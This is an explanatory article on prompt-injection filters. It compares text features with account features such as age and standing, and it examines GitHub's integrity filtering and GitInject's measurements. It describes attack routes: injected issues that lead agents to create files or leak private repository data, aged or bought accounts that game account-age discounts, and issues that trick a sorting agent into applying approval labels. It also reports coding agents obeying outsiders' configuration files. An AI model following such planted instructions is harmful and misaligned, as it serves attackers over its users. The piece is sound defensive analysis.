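# Account features in prompt-injection detection: how attackers game them and how classifiers can be hardened

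## What a prompt-injection filter can know about a message and its sender

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider places text in material that an AI system reads, worded so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. Suppose the maintainer of a software project asks an AI assistant to sort new issues (public reports in which anyone can describe a fault) by urgency. A stranger's comment describes a small layout problem, then asks any AI assistant to rank this issue first. If the assistant complies, a minor problem goes to the top of the maintainer's list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious example, in which a bug report leads a bug-fixing agent to create a file that its user never asked for. Such attacks work because the software joins the user's task and the outsider's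 data into one string of text, and nothing stops the data from containing instructions.

Besides issue comments, prompt injections can arrive in sources such as web pages, PDFs, emails, code comments, repository files, calendar descriptions and database records (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

A common defence is a filter, or detector, which is a trained classifier that marks incoming text as injection or harmless before the AI system acts on it. In the example, it would sit between the issue tracker and the assistant and hold back any comment it flagged. A filter can also run later. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places its filter after the model proposes an action and before the agent carries it out, so the filter can also use the proposed action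 as input.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters score each message, say from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks a comment that scores 0.83 and lets through one that scores 0.79. Yu and colleagues use two thresholds. The agent proceeds if the score is below the lower one, and the system blocks the action if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, the system may switch off risky tools or ask the user to confirm. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, also set two thresholds on one score, a looser one for review and a stricter one for blocking or asking for confirmation.

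Some filters don't produce a score that an operator could set a threshold on. In the classification task of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, a language model answers 0 or 1 and adds an explanation. To make such a filter stricter, the operator has to reword its instructions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes a systematic way to do this. The operator chooses what share of attacks the filter may miss, and the method searches for instructions that keep misses below that limit.

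A filter can miss injections or flag harmless messages. Suppose a project receives 1,010 comments in a month, of which 10 are injections, and the filter flags 8 of the injections and 20 of the 1,000 harmless comments. The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, is only 2%, but 20 of the 28 flagged comments are harmless. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) make the same point about real traffic in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. Harmless prompts usually dominate that traffic, so even a modest false positive rate can make a filter unusable. The rate can also be much higher. A text detector tested by Hashmi and colleagues flagged 65.2% of harmless prompts that were full of words attackers like to use. Training on similar harmless prompts reduced the rate to 0.6%.

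The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. It differs from the share of attacks that the filter misses, because the AI system may ignore an injection that gets through. If the assistant obeys one of the two missed comments, the rate is 10%. The gap was much wider in a public Microsoft challenge, analysed by Hashmi and colleagues, in which contestants attacked an email assistant. Of 370,724 submissions in the first phase, 50.62% got past the defences, 11.11% made the assistant use a tool, and 0.814% achieved everything the contestant wanted. In the second phase, the full success rate was 0.337%.

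These figures are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. Someone who made 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.814% chance of success, would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measures whole sessions, counting an attacker as having failed only if the defence stops every attempt in the session. It is also why an operator might want to know who is sending the attempts.

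AUC measures how well a filter ranks messages, without reference to a threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two injections score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless comments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The injection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, but a threshold of 0.7 would still miss one of the two injections. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that saw only the text of the current turn had an AUC of 0.85 but caught only 15% of the malicious cases. This shows that a filter can have a respectable AUC and still miss most attacks. The 15% is a poor guide to text filters in general, though, because Yu and colleagues built their test conversations to spread the signs of an attack over several turns.

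### Whose account is it?

The attacker may be the user who talks to the AI system directly, or a third party whose email, comment or web page the system reads. Pfister and colleagues call these direct and indirect attacks. (Their preferred general term is "prompt attack", since some authors use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.)

Where a filter can get useful account data depends on whether the attack is direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker is a user of the chatbot and has an account with its operator, who can see when the account was opened and how it has been used since. In an indirect attack, the signed-in user is the victim, so a clean record on that account doesn't help the filter judge the text. The attacker's account, if there is one, is on another platform, such as a code-hosting site, mail provider or shop, and the filter gets only the data that platform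 shares.

| Text the AI system reads | Account behind it | What a filter might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message from a signed-in user | The user's account with the AI service | Sign-up date, rate of requests, earlier flagged messages |
| Comment on a project's issue | The commenter's account on the hosting platform | Account age and past contributions, if the platform shares them |
| Email | A mailbox at some provider | Address, and earlier mail to the same recipient |
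| Product review | A customer account at the shop | Whatever the shop records about its reviewers |
| Anonymous web page | None | Nothing about an account |

The last row is a hard limit. Web domains also have ages and reputations, but these describe the site, which may carry text from thousands of people. Even when the account is known, it doesn't always belong to the author. If a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's email that contains an injection, the account data describe the colleague even though the stranger wrote the injection.

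### Three sorts of input

A text feature is a classifier input computed from the message itself. Akinrele and Gowda compare counts of words and word pairs, numerical representations of meaning, fine-tuned language models, and hand-written scoring rules. The rules add points for traits such as an attempt to cancel earlier instructions and subtract points when the message merely discusses prompt injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) covers detectors that monitor the AI model's internal activity while it processes a message, which also start from the text.

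Text can hint at a second writer without naming one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that slides a window over a document and measures shifts in style, on the theory that an injected passage has a different author from the rest. On a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, the detector scored 1.000 on the paper's own synthetic test set but 0.000 on 50 business documents that nobody had used to design it.

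An account feature is a classifier input computed from the sender's account. The usual ones are the account's age, frequency of activity and past record. For example, an account might be four years old, have posted twice today, and have had thirty contributions accepted. An account identifier, such as a user ID, refers to only one account, so it gives the classifier no information about accounts it has not yet seen. Operators still need identifiers to look up an account's history, but they can choose whether to give the classifier the ID itself or only the numbers computed from that history.

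The inputs also differ in how much money, time and effort an attacker must spend to change them. An attacker can reword a comment in seconds but can only make a new account older by waiting, although they may be able to get one that is already old.

Session features are easily confused with account features. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) score a conversation as a whole, because a series of acceptable messages can add up to a harmful conversation. Yu and colleagues compute 42 features from prompts, tool use and the course of the session. Some are modelled on fraud detection, such as a flag for an email recipient that did not appear in normal traffic. Both systems use the record of a single conversation, without the account's age or earlier activity.

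### What published filters use

Most published filters use text alone. Munirathinam's review of open-source tools found hand-written patterns, fine-tuned text classifiers and look-ups against stored attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, sorts the detection of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules) by whether the detector examines the model's input, output or internal state. Sender information sometimes goes unused even when it is available. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues took their attacks from a competition dataset that lists a session ID and time for each submission, but trained on only the text column. The email detector by Hashmi and colleagues has six components, including a check for actions the user never requested, but none measures the sender's reputation.

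The exceptions are mostly in products. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each end user, computed from the user's requests and behaviour. The score exists only if the business running the application sends a user ID with each request, and Microsoft advises checking it against other signals before suspending anyone. The harm categories on that page are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so the score is more a model for an injection filter than an example of one. Microsoft's wider abuse monitoring also considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Microsoft's healthcare agent service is a closer example, since it blocks an end user after several problematic prompts in a short period and requires a jailbreak filter to be on. These measures all concern the direct user. For third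 parties, GitHub filters some of what AI agents read by the author's standing, and the email-security company Sublime Security reports that it caught a message with hidden text partly because the sender was new to the recipient. This is a vendor's account of one email, and suspicious links and urgent wording also contributed to the detection.

Munirathinam's "fatigue tracker" is the closest thing to an account history in an open-source injection filter. It records each source's messages that score just under the threshold, and lowers the threshold for a source that collects too many. In his test, with the threshold at 0.7, one source sent ten messages that scored 0.65. The filter then blocked an eleventh at 0.63, but passed a message with the same score from another source. The test confirms that the code works as designed, but does not measure how well the tracker would work against people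 trying to beat it.

A short search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no study that measures how attackers evade account features in a prompt-injection filter. A longer search might find one, and companies may have unpublished figures. The existing measurements come mostly from spam and bot detection, and they don't fully apply to prompt injection. Spammers usually need to send many messages, so frequency helps identify them, but an injection attacker may need only one comment, read by one agent with the right permissions.

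### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Jacob and colleagues note that detectors often do well on fixed tests but then fail against such attackers. How far an attacker can adapt depends on the information available to them.

An attacker who knows nothing about the filter sends whatever works on an unprotected system and hopes it gets through. A refusal still shows the attacker that the message failed. Pfister and colleagues study this black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the system's answer or a refusal.

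Knowing which features a filter uses, without seeing any scores, helps an attacker more with account features than with text features. If the filter uses account age, the attacker can guess that older accounts are treated as safer, but if it counts words, the attacker still has to find out which ones.

An attacker who can see the filter's scores can change one thing, resend the message, and check whether the score drops. This is quick for wording but slow for account age, because nobody can add a year to an account on demand, so the attacker needs several accounts of different ages. An attacker with a copy of the whole model can run these experiments in private and send nothing until a message passes.

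A copy of the model does not include the operator's records. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but cannot see what the tracker has stored about each source. He argues that defences built on these hidden records are strictly stronger than those that depend on the released code alone. This seems to overstate the advantage, because attackers know roughly what their own accounts have done, and in his own test the second source started with a clean record.

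## What a classifier learns from account features

Suppose an operator trains a filter on 1,000 injections and many more harmless comments, and includes each commenter's user ID as an input. Three accounts wrote 900 of the injections and nothing else. The filter can then score well by learning three IDs. If the operator sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing, about 180 of the 200 test injections will come from those accounts, so the filter will catch 90% of them with no false positives. It has learned nothing about injections, and the attackers can defeat it by opening new accounts.

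*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mistake in network security, where a model trained on attacks from one range of internet addresses may learn to recognize the range instead of the attacks. Its review of 30 papers from leading security conferences found shortcuts of this kind in 20% of them. In 73%, the model benefited at least partly from information it would not have in real use, for instance because the researchers ignored dates when they split the data.

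One study measured how much a shortcut can inflate a classifier's results. A malware classifier caught 96.4% of malicious Android apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. In the first case, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from.

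Prompt-injection data can easily have the same flaw. If the attacks come from a competition and the harmless messages from an office mail archive, any sender data that differ between the two sources will separate attacks from harmless messages almost perfectly. The score would be weak evidence of how well the filter performs when attackers and ordinary users share one platform.

### Testing on new accounts and later dates

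To test whether a filter depends on particular accounts, the operator can split the data by account, so that everything an account wrote is in either the training data or the test data. The filter that had learned three IDs would catch 90% of injections on a random split and none on a split by account. A filter that had learned something general would score about the same on both.

Even with the ID column deleted, a flexible model can learn to recognize individual accounts, because an exact sign-up date combined with an exact follower count can identify an account as surely as its ID. Splitting the training and test data by account exposes this too. If the operator knows that several accounts belong to one person, they should all go on the same side of the split.

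A split by date trains the filter on messages sent before a certain day and tests it on later ones. This is closer to real use, because attackers change their methods, but it helps only if the operator computes each account feature as it stood when the message arrived. Suppose a dataset lists how many times moderators had flagged each account by the day the data was downloaded. The count for an attacker's first message will include flags that came afterwards, so the test will overstate the filter's accuracy.

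Microsoft's email challenge, whose first-phase results Hashmi and colleagues analysed, shows why both splits matter for injections. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 292 teams made 370,724 submissions in that phase, about 1,270 per team. Only 169,598 of the texts were distinct, because contestants often tried the same email against several defences.

Effort also varied widely between teams. Those that eventually beat the text classifier on a given level made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. Since counts can't be negative, a spread that large means a few teams made far more attempts than the rest. A random split would put near-copies of those teams' emails in both the training and test sets. Each released record includes a team ID and a time, which Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using to split the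 data.

The second phase was held a few weeks after the first, and splitting the data by date reveals changes in detection rates that a random mixture of the two phases would hide. Among emails that had made the assistant call its email tool, the first version of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60.4% of those from the first phase and 42.5% of those from the second. The later contestants had to write new attacks because they faced stronger defences, including a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. However, one version of a detector that monitors a model's internal activity improved from 76.1% to 89.6%.

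A classifier can lose a shortcut and still keep most of its accuracy if it is retrained. Arp and colleagues tested two systems that identify programmers by their code, using entries to a coding competition. Many contestants had pasted the same unused template into every entry. Deleting the unused code from the test entries cut accuracy by 48%, but after the systems were retrained without it, they were only 6% and 7% less accurate than at first. The data had always contained information about personal style, but the systems had relied on the templates because they were easier to learn. By analogy, an operator who removes user IDs should retrain the filter before judging how useful the other features are.

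### How long a ban on one account lasts

User IDs are still the right input for blocking an account once an operator has caught the attacker using it. The block works until the attacker opens another account. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) measured how long that takes on Wikipedia.

In groups of accounts that moderators had traced to one person, researchers found 8,551 cases in which that person opened a new account after a ban on an old one. The median gap was about 4 days and 20 hours, although some people returned much later. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old ones, but in 31.8% of cases the new account lasted longer than the old one.

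A new account has almost no history, so Niverthi and colleagues compared it with accounts that moderators had already banned. After the new account's third edit, their classifier measured how closely its pages, wording and comments matched those of a banned account. They left out usernames, which ban evaders can change easily. They trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, and removed comparison accounts that would have appeared in both sets.

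The AUC was 0.853. With timing features alone, such as sign-up dates and the gap since the ban, it was 0.499, no better than guessing. The timing score was low partly because the researchers had chosen harmless accounts opened within a day of each evader's, so the sign-up date could not separate the groups. The score of 0.853 is more informative because it shows that a person's habits can carry over to an account the classifier has never seen.

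These results cover only evaders whom moderators caught, and the rest may be harder to detect. Moderators identify about 10% of evaders on Reddit, according to company statistics that Niverthi and colleagues cite. The method also depends on evaders returning to the same pages and writing enough to compare. An injection attacker who posts one comment from each account, on a different project each time, would leave much less to match.

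### Account history compared with text

Without identifiers, an operator can still use numbers such as account age and posting frequency. The most direct comparison of such features with text comes from bot detection. In *Account-history features for social bot detection* (June 2026), the independent researcher Katyal tested both on 2,432 Twitter accounts, of which people had labelled 1,045 as bots and 1,387 as human.

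Katyal computed 24 account features, including age, posts per day, follower and following counts, profile completeness, and the pattern of letters and digits in the name. The 12 text features were simple counts taken from the account's self-description and one post, such as length and number of links. The main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.977 with account features alone, 0.830 with text features alone, and 0.981 with both.

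These figures are averages over five splits of the data. For the attack tests, Katyal trained once on 70% of the accounts and tested on the other 730. The first test imitated a bot operator who has a language model rewrite each post. To do this, a program reduced links, hashtags and mentions to human levels and removed runs of capital letters and repeated punctuation. The second, harsher test replaced the bots' text feature values with values drawn from human accounts.

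| AUC on the 730 test accounts | Text features | Account features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' text unchanged | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Bots' posts rewritten | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Text feature values replaced | 0.466 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

With 730 accounts, 0.466 is hard to distinguish from 0.5, though Katyal describes it as well below chance. One would expect a result near chance once the bots' text features come from humans.

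Neither test altered an account feature, so the classifier had to produce the same scores in the account column each time. A classifier that used only the number of letters in the account name would have been just as stable, however inaccurate. The experiment shows that account features can separate these bots from these humans, and that simple text features are easy to defeat. It doesn't measure how well account features work when someone tries to fake them.

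Katyal explicitly excludes from the paper's threat model aged accounts that attackers buy, accounts they build up patiently, and accounts they steal. The threat model does let attackers set profile fields as they like when they open an account, so they could already manipulate about half of the 24 features, those describing names and profile completeness. Removing either the name features or the profile features lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, compared with 0.010 for the features based on account age. That is reassuring about easy profile changes, but it makes the missing test of aged accounts more important.

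The abstract and conclusion recommend relying mainly on account features. The paper twice calls the account-only and combined classifiers "statistically indistinguishable", but its own significance test found a difference between them (p = 0.008). The difference in AUC is only 0.0035, so "similar in practice" would have been fair. However, at the standard threshold, the combined classifier wrongly flagged 9 of the 416 humans in the test data, while the account-only classifier wrongly flagged 14. These numbers are small, but an operator with mostly harmless traffic would want to know whether the gap is real.

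The data also make the task look easier than it would be for most operators. They date from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verified badges, and 46% of the human accounts had a badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. The geometric mean number of followers was about 9,800 for the human accounts and 175 for the bots. To some extent, the classifier was separating well-known people from bots. An ordinary developer who has just joined a code-hosting site has few followers and a short history, and might look more like the bots.

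The text features were also a weak baseline, because they were counts from one post and a short self-description. A model that uses the meaning of the text might have done much better before the attack, after it, or both. Katyal didn't use a real language model to rewrite the posts, because there was no public, labeled collection of confirmed AI-written bot accounts.

The largest difference from prompt injection is that a bot detector classifies accounts, while an injection filter classifies messages. An account's history is direct evidence about the account but less direct evidence about a message, because most messages from new accounts are harmless and an attacker can steal or buy an account with a good record. Many injection attackers would also have little history to examine. Even in Katyal's data, the account-only classifier did worst on the quarter of accounts with the fewest posts,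 though its AUC there was still 0.957.

### Letting the attacker change account data

*BotSSCL* (Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2024) tests a bot detector against a simulated attacker who can change some account data. The detector combines account data, the text of posts, data about the posts such as likes, and the timing of posts. The attacker has about $1,000 to spend on 1,000 fake accounts and can query the classifier repeatedly but cannot see inside it.

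A program then searched for changes that would reverse the classifier's decision on 200 accounts. For the account data, it could change only the number of followers and the number of accounts followed, each between 0 and 1,000. The attacker could plausibly change these numbers by having the fake accounts follow one another. After about ten hours, the search had reversed one of the 200 decisions.

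The classifier used 33 account features, including account age and verified status, but the program could change only two of the 33, so the result may overstate the classifier's resistance. An attacker who buys a several-year-old account gets a different age, posting history and set of social connections all at once. The experiment does not measure how often that would work.

The other results suggest that the search also missed attacks among the changes it was allowed to make. Changing only the timing of posts succeeded for 12.5% of accounts, but changing account data, post data and timing together succeeded for only 4%. A thorough search of the combined changes should do at least as well as changing timing alone, since it could always choose to change only the timing. The percentages are therefore better read as the least an attacker could achieve.

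Half of the 200 accounts belonged to humans, and making a human's account look like a bot doesn't help a bot operator. If all 25 successful timing changes were on bot accounts, a quarter of the bots escaped detection, but Akhtar and colleagues don't say how many were. They argue that slower posting would defeat the purpose of a bot, which has to post often to create a false trend. That may be true of bots, but an injection attacker may need only one comment.

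Akhtar and colleagues also trained their classifier on one collection of Twitter accounts and tested it on another from a different source, which Katyal could do only informally, on a sample without labels. They compared it with BotHunter, an earlier random forest that works mainly from account data, and scored both by F1, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that were correct.

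BotHunter scored 70 on one collection when trained on accounts from that collection, and 47 when trained on the other. On the second collection, the same change lowered its score from 61 to 51. The researchers' own classifier fell less, from 79 to 67 and from 77 to 68. They had an interest in BotHunter scoring poorly, so the comparison between the two systems deserves some caution, but both systems scored lower on each collection when trained on the other. What they learned from one set of bots applied only partly to the other, even though both sets came from the same platform and no attacker was responding to the classifier.

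### How age buys room for a suspicious message

Even if account features predict attacks well, combining them with text can create an opening. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up, and a small invented example shows what happens. Let *t* be how suspicious the text looks, from 0 to 1, and let *a* be the account's age in years, with anything above 3 counted as 3. The filter computes

score = −1 + 5*t* − 1.2*a*

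and flags the message if the score is 0 or more. For a new account, *a* is 0, so the filter flags any message with *t* of at least 0.20. For an account three years old, the age term subtracts 3.6, and the filter flags only messages with *t* of at least 0.92.

Training could produce such weights if old accounts rarely sent attacks in the training data, because subtracting points for age would then have prevented many false positives. For example, a long-standing contributor's bug report that quotes an injection might have *t* = 0.70, and the filter would rightly let it through.

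However, an attacker can use the same discount. Suppose an injection has *t* = 0.85. From a new account it scores 3.25, far above the threshold, but from a three-year-old account the same text scores −0.35 and passes. Each year of account age offsets 0.24 in *t*, so an attacker who knows the rule can judge whether it is easier to improve the wording or get an older account, which may be for sale. The weights reflect attackers who had no reason to care about account age, and they may become inaccurate once attackers know about them.

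The three-year cap on age limits the damage. Without it, a four-year-old account would get a discount of 4.8, and the filter could not flag even a message with *t* = 1. The remaining discount is still unsafe, because the average bot in Katyal's data was 3.9 years old at the reference date and would have received all of it.

Katyal's combined classifier also relied mostly on account features, though it is not a simple sum. Its 12 most influential features were all account features, so replacing the text values lowered its AUC only from 0.984 to 0.978. Relying this heavily on the account could be dangerous in an injection filter, where the harmful part is the text, because an attacker whose account looked human enough might be able to write almost anything.

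An alternative is to let account features raise suspicion but never lower it. If the operator would flag messages at *t* = 0.60 knowing nothing about the sender, the filter can flag any message whose *t* is at least 0.60 or whose added score is at least 0. A poor account can then cause a message to be flagged when its text alone would not, but a good account cannot prevent a flag once *t* reaches 0.60.

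| Age of account | Added score flags from | One-way rule flags from |
|---|---|---|
| New | *t* = 0.20 | *t* = 0.20 |
| 1 year | *t* = 0.44 | *t* = 0.44 |
| 2 years | *t* = 0.68 | *t* = 0.60 |
| 3 years or more | *t* = 0.92 | *t* = 0.60 |

The injection with *t* = 0.85 now fails from every account. An older account still helps the attacker, since a message with *t* = 0.50 passes from a two-year-old account and fails from a new one. But no account can now get a message through that a filter without account features would have blocked.

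A one-way rule causes more false positives among established users. The filter now holds back the long-standing contributor's bug report with *t* = 0.70, because the account's good record can't count in its favour. How much this matters depends on the text filter. A detector that often flags harmless prompts for their wording, like the one Hashmi and colleagues tested, would go on flagging them whoever had sent them. An operator with a text filter that poor would be tempted to let account history clear the false positives, which would give attackers with old accounts the same exemption.

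## How GitHub uses an author's standing to decide what an AI agent reads

The code-hosting site GitHub has a defence against prompt injection, called integrity filtering, that filters text according to who wrote it. It is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system in which a project's maintainers describe a routine job, such as sorting new issues, and an AI agent does it on a schedule or when a chosen event occurs. Integrity filtering uses a fixed rule rather than a trained model, so anyone can work out exactly which accounts can get text past it.

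### From request to filtered reply

Suppose an agent that sorts issues asks GitHub for the latest ones. The reply passes through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub. According to GitHub's reference documentation as of May 2026, the gateway gives each issue or comment an integrity level based on the author's relation to the project, whether maintainers have merged the item (accepted it into the project's code), and whether the project is public. The gateway removes every item below the minimum level set by the maintainers before the agent receives the list, and logs each removal with the author's username and the reason.

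GitHub bases this decision on the author's relation to the project, not on the wording of the item. It already records this relation as an account feature, with values such as owner, member, collaborator and contributor. The value does not depend on the account's age or number of contributions, so a person with one merged fix has the same standing as a person with two hundred. It is also specific to each project, so a well-known developer with a ten-year record elsewhere counts as an outsider on a project they have never worked on.

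| Level | What qualifies on a public project |
|---|---|
| merged | Pull requests (proposed code changes) that maintainers have merged, and code in the main branch, whoever wrote it |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from inside the project; recognized bots; items by users on the project's trusted list |
| unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
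| none | Items by people with no relation to the project or no history of contributing |
| blocked | Items by users on the project's block list |

Maintainers can set the minimum at any of the first four levels. The gateway always removes blocked items, even when the minimum is "none". The minimum on public projects defaults to "approved", which keeps the agent from reading anything an ordinary outsider has posted. Private projects have no filter by default, and GitHub counts everything in them as approved.

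GitHub recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "none" for jobs such as spam detection, where people review the agent's output. Its advice on sorting issues is less consistent. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, sets the sorting agent's minimum at "unapproved" but also says the agent sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users. These statements conflict under the table's definitions, because a stranger's bug report is at "none" and the gateway would remove it. An earlier version of GitHub's reference documentation listed such sorting bots as a use for "none". Maintainers who want an agent to sort strangers' reports should probably use that setting.

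### Which decision wins

Maintainers can override an item's starting level with two lists of users and two kinds of label. The gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, its level is at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, its level is at least "approved".
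5. Otherwise, it keeps its starting level.

An issue with both kinds of label therefore counts as "none", and no label can rescue an item by a blocked user.

The block list and the trusted list contain account identifiers. Blocking a stranger matters only when the minimum is "none", since a higher minimum removes the stranger's items anyway. Blocking is more useful against an account that already has some standing.

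Maintainers can also endorse or reject an item with an emoji reaction, if they switch this feature on. The order of precedence above omits reactions. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an article by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, includes them but omits refusal labels. In that version, a maintainer's thumbs-down overrides the trusted list, approval labels and any thumbs-up, and the block list overrides everything. In both versions, a negative decision overrides a positive one.

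Some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts. The filter on those steps applies the minimum level but ignores both lists and both kinds of label. A setup step can therefore still fetch comments from a colleague's hijacked account after maintainers have blocked it, because the comments start at the "approved" level. This matters if the step then passes them to the agent.

### Five sample items

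The table applies the rules to five items on a public project, first with the default minimum and then with the lower minimum GitHub suggests for sorting issues.

| Item | Level | Minimum "approved" | Minimum "unapproved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue | none | Removed | Removed |
| A comment by someone with one merged fix | unapproved | Removed | Read |
| A maintainer's comment | approved | Read | Read |
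| A stranger's issue that a maintainer has given an approval label | approved | Read | Read |
| A comment from a hijacked maintainer account | approved | Read | Read |

A single merged spelling correction can raise an account from "none" to "unapproved", and attackers have sometimes earned contributor status to exploit it. Even an unmerged pull request may be enough, since GitHub also puts first-time contributors at "unapproved".

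The account cannot reach "approved" through further corrections alone. Someone with authority over the project has to invite the person as a collaborator, add them to the trusted list, or endorse the item itself. The invented filter let each year of account age offset some suspicious wording, but here an attacker gains nothing by waiting. After the first contribution, more work helps only if it persuades a maintainer to act. Integrity filtering also works alongside the agent's own content filtering, so the agent may still refuse even a maintainer's comment because of its wording.

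Endorsement is an alternative to trusting an author's accumulated history. The approval in the fourth row applies to one issue, and the same stranger's next issue starts at "none" again, so an attacker has to get past a person each time. This takes maintainers' time and depends on how carefully they read. Some text in an issue doesn't appear on the normal page, so a maintainer could approve an injection without seeing it. GitHub removes this kind of hidden text before passing an issue to its Copilot cloud agent, a separate product that writes code on request.

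Software can also misapply approval labels. GitHub says the gateway checks that the label is present, but doesn't say whether it checks who added it. GitHub Next's example of an approval label is "triaged", which a sorting agent might also apply. If a project let a sorting agent read strangers' issues and add that label, an attacker could write an issue that tricks the agent into labeling it. The issue would then be promoted to "approved", and agents that change code would read it. A project can avoid this by letting only people apply approval labels.

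The filter treats the hijacked account in the last row exactly like the maintainer who owns it. The same problem arises without hijacking when a maintainer pastes a stranger's text into a comment, as with a forwarded email.

### Why GitHub doesn't rely on text filtering

GitHub Next accepts that text filtering helps, since most models are trained to ignore malicious instructions and a filter can block obviously suspicious comments. But it objects that attackers adapt by rewording an injection, splitting it across several fields or surrounding it with harmless text. Maintainers then have to keep deciding how strict the filter can be before its false positives make the system unusable. GitHub Next gives no measurements to support this, though false positives were common with the text detector that Hashmi and colleagues tested.

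Rewording a comment doesn't change its author's relation to the project, so it doesn't change how the rule treats the comment. The rule does depend on the maintainers' accounts and judgement. Its main limit, which GitHub Next acknowledges, is that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the system will still label them "approved".

Integrity filtering also does not stop an agent from leaking data from one project to another, because it controls only what the agent reads. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a leak demonstrated by the security company Noma Security. The workflow ran when someone assigned an issue, could read the organization's private projects, and could post public comments. Hidden instructions in a public issue led the agent to reveal private data in a comment.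 Whether integrity filtering would have stopped this depends on the minimum level, since at the default a stranger's issue should not reach the agent. Forkast reports that GitHub's recommended precautions included restrictions by author and limiting each agent's access to a single project.

GitHub assumes that some injections will get through. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes its other defenses, which include a firewall, an isolated container without passwords or access keys, and a check on everything the agent wants to post. For example, maintainers can limit an agent to three pull requests per run. These defenses also limit the damage from a hijacked maintainer account.

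### Approval for first-time contributors

GitHub used an author's record to control automation before AI agents were common. Projects often run automatic tests on each pull request, and attackers submitted pull requests that mined cryptocurrency on the test machines. In April 2021, GitHub began to hold test runs on pull requests from first-time contributors until someone with write access (permission to change the project's code) approved them. A few months later, it gave maintainers more control over when the rule applied (GitHub, 2021).

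An approval covers only the current version of the code, so any change requires a new approval. GitHub's description of approval labels for issues doesn't include this limit, so maintainers who use those labels should check what happens when the author edits an issue after approval.

The original rule held back only first-time contributors, so one accepted contribution was enough to escape it. It also didn't protect against stolen accounts that already had standing. In July 2026, after attackers had used stolen credentials to add malicious workflows, GitHub (2026) began to hold suspicious runs on public projects, regardless of who started them. Someone with write access must approve such a run while signed in on the website. This presumably stops an attacker who has stolen only an API access key, but perhaps not one who can sign in as the maintainer.

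GitHub has also released a public preview of a feature that lets administrators allow a person to contribute code but not start automated workflows. By default, everyone with write access can do both. Restricting a person's access this way makes their account less useful to a thief.

### What GitInject measured

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) provide the best available measurement of how well an author check protects against prompt injection, in *GitInject*. They created temporary projects on GitHub, installed real workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and attacked them as an outsider would. Simulations would have been a poor substitute, since the best of three simulated test environments predicted only four of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, and the other two predicted none.

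The most effective attacks used configuration files. Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions from the project's owners. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the workflow may load it before the agent begins its review, in which case the agent treats the outsider's text as the owners' instructions. Seven of the nine models followed at least one malicious instruction delivered this way. Excluding attacks that only ran up costs, just three did so when the instruction was in the description of a pull request or issue.

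Isbarov and colleagues tested the defences with nine attacks that arrived by pull request and five harmless review tasks, running each five times. The author check let the agent run only for people on a trusted list. The table's "three cheap measures" were keeping GitHub's access token out of the agent's working files, restricting the commands the agent could run, and deleting Markdown files, the format of the configuration files in these attacks.

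| Defence | Attacks that worked, of 9 | Harmless tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Access token kept out of working files | 6 | 5 |
| Three cheap measures | 2 | 4 |
| Author check | 0 | 4 |
| Three cheap measures and author check | 0 | 3 |

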